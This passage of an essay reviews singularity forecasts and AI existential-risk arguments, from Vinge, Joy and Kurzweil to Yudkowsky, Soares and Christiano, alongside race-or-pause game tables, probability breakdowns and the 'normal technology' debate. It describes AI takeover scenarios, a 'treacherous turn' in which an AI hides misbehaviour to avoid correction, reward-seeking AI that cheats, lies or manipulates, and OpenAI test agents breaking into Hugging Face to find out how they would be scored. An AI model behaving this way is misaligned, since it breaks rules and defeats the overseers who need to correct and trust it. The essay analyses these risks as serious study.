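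Even his best case troubled him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself. Once it had grown enough, it might feel little kinship with the person it had been.

Vinge's hope about initial conditions is hard to reconcile with his argument about competition. If rivals abandon every restriction that puts them at a disadvantage, they should abandon initial conditions that do the same. He needed a reason to think that early choices would last, such as the first machines passing their aims on to their successors, but he didn't give one.

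### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, began to worry because of a singularity forecast. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the day in autumn 1998 when he met Kurzweil at a conference. He came to think that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". He singled out these technologies because their products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a machine or microbe that reproduces can go on doing damage, and making one might take knowledge but no rare materials.

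Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up research that was too dangerous. He had concluded from the history of the atomic bomb that such a project can become hard to stop once it is under way, so scientists had to think about the consequences before they started. He was encouraged that the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries.

Kurzweil had predicted these technologies himself, so he could hardly deny that they were feasible. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he replied that they were inevitable and that the answer was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". The futurist Max More went further in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, arguing that nobody could get all six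 billion people then alive to give up the technologies, and that trying to force them would be a frightening dystopia. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect.

But Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment. For instance, he supported a guideline against nanotechnologists developing machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. This concedes a good deal to Joy. If researchers can agree not to build one kind of machine, then not everything feasible is inevitable, and the argument is about which kinds they can give up and how anyone would check. More's example is also weaker than it sounds. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but about nine have them now.

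### Good's change of mind

Like Joy, Good turned gloomy around this time. The public learned of his 1998 note, with its change from "survival" to "extinction", only through Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who went to Virginia after Good's death to research a book. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for decades, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, then gave him a copy of the note. Nobody had read it out at the award ceremony, and Barrat thinks Pendleton was probably the only person besides Good who knew it existed.

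No second source confirms the note, and it suited Barrat, who was writing a book about how AI could end the human era. But he quotes several sentences of it and names the woman who gave it to him, and she had remembered the change of mind before she found the document. The report is probably accurate. We learn little about AI from it, though, because Vinge had already made the argument from competition at more length.

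### Why later pessimists think control is so hard

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that his institute's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". Although the title was a joke, he was sincerely pessimistic. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely doomed because aligning AI is extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He still wanted people to maximise the log odds of survival.

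If p is the chance of survival, the log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Raising p from 1 to 2 percent roughly doubles the odds, which adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50 to 67 percent. Someone who counts bits can therefore feel that their work matters even when the outlook is terrible. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* reads the post as a guard against people's tendency to do nothing when no action has a decent chance of success. But log odds rise whenever p rises, so both measures rank plans in the same order, and the change of scale affects only how progress feels. The reply about "outs", a card player's term for the cards that could still win the game, accepts Yudkowsky's premises for the sake of argument but objects that his framing is demotivating.

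Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something other than what its makers intended, would use the world's resources in ways that left no room for people, and would win any conflict, so that nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

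*Book Review* specifies that the claim applies only to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, and the reviewer would still qualify it with "probably". Lawfare objects that the thesis depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

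These questions don't depend on when superintelligence arrives. People can accept or reject the whole argument whether they expect it next year or in fifty years. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once gave 2010 as the latest date by which nanotechnology would destroy humanity, and adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That failed prediction is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to give a machine the intended aims. Timing matters mainly because a later date leaves more time to learn how.

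Christiano argued for years against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden takeoff, but he is now nearly as alarmed as Yudkowsky. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures he gave in Toronto in November and opens with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president would be as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the American military.

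Christiano argues that because training rewards high scores, it can produce AI that wants high scores and will cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The attack is good evidence that capable agents will break rules to do well on a test, but because those exceptions are large, it is much weaker evidence that they would go on to seize power.

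He has no quantitative model and calls any number a subjective opinion. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. A steady 4 percent a year would add up to about 11.5 percent over three years, so he evidently expected the yearly risk to rise. By November he had raised from 50 percent to about two-thirds his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, partly because of October's advances in mathematics.

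The three years in his warning come from forecasts of automated AI research, but the danger comes from the state of the control methods. If automation took fifteen years, the warning would apply later, and it would still hold unless someone had used the time to find better methods. He also says the risk depends on how companies build AI. He puts it at roughly a coin flip if they build it in the fastest and easiest way, and he hopes it is much lower if they don't.

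### From "it is coming" to "nothing can be done"

Despair requires two beliefs, that people cannot stop the machines and that they cannot control them. Few of these writers hold both.

| Writer | Can people stop or slow it? | Can people control it? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | No | Not by confinement or rules | Shape the initial conditions |
| Good, 1998 | No | Apparently not | None |
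| Joy, 2000 | Yes | Doubtful | Give up the most dangerous research |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | Only in narrow areas | Largely | Guidelines and oversight |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Yes | Not with current techniques | Halt development |
| Christiano, 2026 | Yes, at a cost | Not reliably yet | Slow down and improve security |

Only Good's note leaves people nothing to do. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt, which would be pointless if they thought it impossible, and on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* web page "Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?" they describe early conversations with officials in Washington as promising. Pessimism about alignment made their institute, MIRI, more politically active, and in its 2024 strategy it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research.

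The belief that nobody can stop the machines depends on the competition argument, and competition does not always have the result Vinge expected. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the players may race or pause depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and whether the prize exists.

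A simpler example shows why the risk matters so much. Suppose the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10, but each side gets −100 if control is lost. If both pause, each gets 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win, but haste makes a loss of control 1.5 times as likely as when only one races. The last three columns give the average result for the side making the choice.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Racing alone | Pausing while the rival races | Both racing |
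|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | +4.5 | −14.5 | −7.5 |
| 10% | 15% | −1 | −19 | −15 |
| 30% | 45% | −23 | −37 | −45 |

At a 5 percent risk, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and Vinge is right. At 10 percent, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on whether they can check on each other. At 30 percent, each should pause even if its rival doesn't. These choices depend on how large the competitors believe the risk is, and evidence can change that belief. Vinge's claim that even governments in deadly fear would carry on holds only if the prize is worth the danger to them, or if at least one competitor, even among many, isn't afraid.

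Past agreements fit this fairly well. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missiles, which satellites can count. Joy's favourite example, the 1972 convention against biological weapons, is less encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes when seen from outside. Inspectors could count chips more easily, but a limit on chips would not stop anyone from finding more efficient methods.

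These were also agreements about weapons, which earn little money in peacetime, whereas AI is a business. Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion. This makes the precedents weaker, and none of them shows that people can prevent a technology forever. But governments have slowed dangerous technologies for decades while still competing, and a delay that long would greatly help someone trying to solve alignment.

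Vinge also assumed that if one country held back, another would get there first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI companies are six to seven months behind the leading American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too. The evidence is scarce, but the estimate suggests that the United States could go more slowly for some months without losing its lead. That would not be enough time if alignment needs many years.

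### Slowing down in 2026

Many of the people building AI want help to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that competitive pressure keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow down together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo on a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among AI's creators, some of whom want an outside force to stop them. If enough of them feel this way, the prediction that nobody will stop becomes partly self-fulfilling.

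In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, but governments did not. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The companies' leaders were talking as though they were in the second row of the table, while both governments were acting as though they were in the first.

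Congress has made little progress since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills, none of which is law. All would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say the Trump administration in effect already does. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the only one that deals directly with speed. It would let a federal AI centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into building them. Most of its measures would begin after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely before the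 end of 2027. On that timetable, the part of the bill that matters is its emergency power to halt development, which would take effect almost immediately.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no law required the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

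Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what such measures achieve:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
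| 60-to-90-day wait, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to one AI model after another and keep the newest AI from contributing to research. All these numbers come from the same family of models that badly underestimated AI's effect on research in 2026, so the contrast between the measures is more reliable than the exact delays.

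The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider can confirm the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. The post considers the delay real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If so, competition did not prevent Anthropic from giving up some time, even though its American rivals are only a few months behind, but it may well have kept the delay short.

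Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at a deal with China, which is far more than Anthropic is offering. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. The Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such a deal, with a pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan's picture of cooperating world leaders to a fairy tale. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small without a pause. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

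A long pause also has a practical problem, which Christiano raised in an interview that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. If a company builds a very powerful system and holds it back for safety, somebody may steal the system, or the methods for building it, and carry on without the precautions. Security therefore has to improve before a long pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. This work may do more for a later slowdown than the two or three days.

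## What a forecast does and does not imply about existential risk

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. Moravec was content to see humanity replaced, Vinge feared it, and Kurzweil looked forward to joining the machines. They could roughly agree on the timing and still disagree about what would follow because humanity's survival depends mostly on things other than the date.

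### From a date to a conclusion about survival

To get from a forecast to a conclusion about existential risk, someone has to answer five questions, whether or not they write them down:

1. Will somebody build AI far more capable than people, and by when?
2. How fast will it improve once it gets close?
3. Can its developers give it safe aims in the time they have?
4. If they fail, can people notice the mistake and correct it?
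5. If nobody corrects it, how good or bad is the result?

Nearly all singularity forecasts estimate when advanced AI will exist, and models of automated research also estimate how fast it will improve. Neither covers what the AI will aim for, whether people will be able to correct it, or whether the outcome will be good. Public debate often focuses on the outcome instead. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that people argue about whether AGI will help or harm humanity without first settling whether it will transform society at all.

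Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on what someone values. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom included futures in which people survive but never develop into something more than human. Grba objects in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that this puts a fair and sustainable society that stops making major technological progress in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Someone who would be happy with that society will count fewer possible futures as catastrophes than Bostrom does, even if their forecasts are identical.

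Suppose that Anna and Ben both think there is an 80 percent chance of superintelligence by 2040. Their other answers, which are invented for illustration, differ:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by 2040 | 80% | 80% |
| The last stage is a runaway lasting less than a year | 30% | 70% |
| Its aims are unsafe, after a runaway | 30% | 80% |
| Its aims are unsafe, after a slower transition | 10% | 50% |
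| People fail to correct it, after a runaway | 50% | 90% |
| People fail to correct it, after a slower transition | 10% | 40% |
| The uncorrected result is an existential catastrophe | 50% | 90% |
| **Overall chance of catastrophe** | **2%** | **41%** |

If the AI exists, Anna's probability of a runaway that ends in uncorrected, unsafe AI is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 4.5 percent. The slower route adds 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.7 percent, for a total of 5.2 percent. Multiplying this by the 50 percent chance that such an outcome is catastrophic and the 80 percent chance that the AI exists gives an overall probability of catastrophe of about 2 percent.

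If Anna also thinks that humanity has a 10 percent chance of destroying itself in some other way, and that a well-behaved superintelligence would prevent this, she will want one soon, while Ben will want nobody to build one. More evidence about the date would do little to resolve their disagreement. If both became certain that superintelligence would arrive by 2040, Anna's estimate of the risk from it would rise to 3 percent and Ben's to 51 percent. No other single disagreement explains the gap either. If Anna adopted Ben's view on only one of the other questions, whether the speed, the aims, the chance of correction or the badness of the result, her estimate would reach just 4 to 6 percent.

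### Multiplying steps and skipping them

Calculations like Anna's can go badly wrong because every extra step lowers the product, and the person calculating chooses the number of steps. Ten steps at 80 percent each give about 11 percent, so a sceptic can make almost any danger look small by splitting it into enough steps. A pessimist can use the same method to make survival look unlikely, by listing ten things that must go right.

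Another common mistake is to treat the steps as independent. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Multiplying even odds at each stage gives him a less than 2 percent chance of winning. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his odds at the remaining stages should go up. The steps towards an AI catastrophe are probably linked similarly. If developers cannot give a system safe aims because nobody understands how it works, people will also find it harder to notice and correct the mistake.

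A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. Anna and Ben have ignored the possibility that a dictator uses a perfectly obedient superintelligence to take permanent control of the world.

Lifland told AXRP that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that working out specific possibilities in detail is still valuable, even when they are unlikely. Readers of *AI 2027* can go wrong by believing its conclusion because the story is vivid, or by dismissing that conclusion because a detail turned out to be wrong.

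Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, would rather not use such numbers at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose treating AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. The AI Futures Project replies that much the same is true of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, yet governments still have to plan for one.

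Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should put Anna's 2 percent or Ben's 41 percent into a cost-benefit analysis as if it were a measurement. The numbers are more useful for finding out what Anna and Ben disagree about.

People hear "superintelligence by 2030" and take it as the date of extinction or of a cure for cancer. This skips the steps between the forecast and the outcome, and so hides disagreement about them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) distinguished four things that forecasters often conflate: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any other. A new cancer drug, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

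This is a good argument against expecting quick cures, but a weaker one against expecting a quick disaster, because an AI could do enormous harm without clinical trials.

### How the date and the speed matter

Anna and Ben's example holds everything else fixed, but in practice an earlier date can change the other answers. Bostrom's two best-known works on existential risk emphasise different effects of timing.

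In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom wrote that it would be desirable to develop superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers. For example, it could speed up defences against nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also warned that people cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error.

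In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, grows the longer humanity is exposed to it. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the move to superintelligence, and waiting reduces it only if people use the time to prepare. He still saw advantages in developing superintelligence before certain other dangerous technologies, but a later arrival would give people more time to work out how to control it. He also suspected that faster hardware progress was undesirable, because it would let developers build AI by brute force, with less understanding of what they had made. If so, the falling price of computing that Moravec and Kurzweil charted was a reason for concern, even for someone who shared their hopes.

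The speed of a transition affects how many times people can learn from failures. Suppose it takes six months to notice a fault in an AI system, find the cause and fix it. A ten-year transition leaves time for 20 such rounds, a one-year transition for two, and a one-week transition for none.

Even 20 rounds may not be enough. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, to avoid being corrected, and misbehaves once it is strong enough to resist correction. Its good record would then be misleading. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that some faults appear while people can still respond, but not that all of them will.

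The date also determines which work is worth starting. If superintelligence is three years away, a student who begins a doctorate on AI safety today will finish too late. The useful work is then on methods for current systems, security against theft, and emergency powers that governments can use immediately. If it is thirty years away, it makes sense to train researchers, study basic questions and negotiate treaties.

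Governments don't know which of these situations they are in. LawAI's policy proposal, *Radical Optionality*, starts from a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about its benefits and risks. It concludes that governments should focus on keeping their options open. The AI Futures Project argues that even a distant date would not justify waiting, since people now wish that earlier generations had been more careful with antibiotics and had built more nuclear power stations. But early effort can be wasted if nobody knows what the technology will look like. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the first industrial revolution, when planning for an industrial world would have been useful but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

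### If the singularity never comes

In a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", Vinge asked his audience to imagine that nobody ever worked out how to write the software a singularity would require. Large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, demand for faster computers would disappear, and hardware would stop improving. He still thought a singularity was the most likely future, barring a catastrophe.

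He sketched three ways history might then continue: the world might return to the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War, settle into a long golden age, or see civilisation repeatedly collapse and recover. He stressed that existential catastrophes would still be possible without superhuman machines, and thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were humanity's best hope for long-term survival.

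A late date for the singularity means only that one danger is further away, and people who find it reassuring tend to overlook the other dangers. If those add up to a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, moving the singularity from 2030 to 2100 exposes people to an additional risk of almost 7 percent. That doesn't make an early date better, because a badly made superintelligence could be far more dangerous, and less advanced AI could make the other dangers worse.

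### Religion, money and motives

Some critics object to the way of thinking behind singularity forecasts. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. Both groups find the present world badly flawed, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to live there in new and better bodies. The resemblance is real, and Kurzweil has done little to avoid it. Fisher and Severini recount that when he was asked in a documentary whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Bostrom himself complained in *Superintelligence* about the almost millenarian associations that the word "singularity" had picked up.

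A claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. People who warned of nuclear war in the 1950s also described fire from the sky and the end of the world, and the weapons they feared were real. The resemblance is still a good reason to check for wishful thinking. Armstrong and colleagues did this by testing whether forecasters tended to predict that AI would arrive just before their own deaths, and found no sign that they did.

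The computer scientist Nick Szabo also called the singularity a basically religious idea, but he supported this with claims about technology. He argued that every growth curve eventually levels off, that specialised machines would beat any general intelligence in the market, and that machine learning works only where programmers can simulate the world accurately. He is right about growth curves, but machine intelligence could level off near the human level or far above it. His prediction about specialised machines has held up poorly, because a single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems. His claim about simulation has held up better. AI can now learn about the world without programmers simulating it, but it still improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result.

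Grba, an artist and researcher, thinks speculation about AI serves the companies that build it. These companies warn that AGI could be dangerous, then argue that only leading companies with strong internal controls should get a licence to develop it. He adds that readers can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic" in such speculation without changing the meaning.

Both optimists and pessimists have been accused of bad motives. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls the pessimists naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists, while the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link the optimists to authoritarianism and eugenics. Hinton attributes the difference between the two groups to mood and describes himself as "mildly depressed". Even if all of these claims were true, we would still not know whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Motives matter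 more when outsiders have to take a claim on trust, as with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment.

Grba also criticises Bostrom for taking the possibility of superintelligence as obvious, but Bostrom examines five ways of reaching it in the second chapter of *Superintelligence*. Grba sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require that. He argued that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a machine might seize them as a means. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem to have done so mostly to find out how their test would be scored.

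Grba's stronger objection, which Gray also makes, is that people's interests conflict. Developers could solve the technical problem completely and still produce a future that most people would hate.

Fisher and Severini write that a widely believed forecast of an early date could make the transition more dangerous by encouraging a race, even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

### AI as normal technology

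Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they disagree with predictions of a singularity about how quickly this will happen and who will be in control. They expect the full economic effects to take decades, because inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products can each only happen so fast. Narayanan's favourite comparison is with the electrification of factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. It took about forty years to work out that electricity could go wherever a factory needed it, and to rearrange buildings, jobs and training around that.

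The AI Futures Project answers that the pace of adoption depends on the most eager users rather than the most cautious. Hospitals may spend years approving a prediction tool, but in one survey 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies can use a new model immediately. This reply is convincing about research inside the companies but less so about the wider economy, since doctors' use of chatbots has not yet changed how hospitals work.

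Slow adoption is also less reassuring about danger than about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explained in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about the labour market doesn't carry over to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. The same is true of an AI that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

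Narayanan and Kapoor would address these dangers through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They think that trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands gains a few months at most, because rivals catch up and the core techniques are well known. Derek Thompson, the journalist they were answering, accepts their view of the economy but thinks the dangers justify stronger government action. Resilience would help against many kinds of attack, whoever is behind them. It is doubtful that it would work against a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

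They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until they took more measurements. The AI Futures Project compares this attitude with early March 2020, when some people thought a pandemic depended on too many unproven assumptions to worry about. The asteroid comparison is limited because AI researchers, unlike the astronomers, don't know exactly which measurements would settle the question. The pandemic comparison is limited because nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, whereas epidemiologists had seen many pandemics before Covid.

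In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), the two sides jointly wrote that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models. Both policies make sense whether someone expects superintelligence in 2030 or never. The two sides also agreed that if AI able to do virtually everything people do were built and in use within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

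One of their shared predictions already looks wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but less than a year after they made that prediction, it was proving famous theorems. In his July talk, Narayanan had said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science. He had also said that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, which include proofs, so the autumn's results contradict his view of AI creativity more than his general framework.

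Narayanan now says that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. This is a fair condition, but it means people cannot use the framework to rule out an intelligence explosion. He doubts one will happen because he thinks the real obstacles lie outside the laboratory, in trials, regulation and experience of the world. The history of electricity will be a poor guide if AI companies can get around those obstacles, or if an AI can become dangerous without getting around them.
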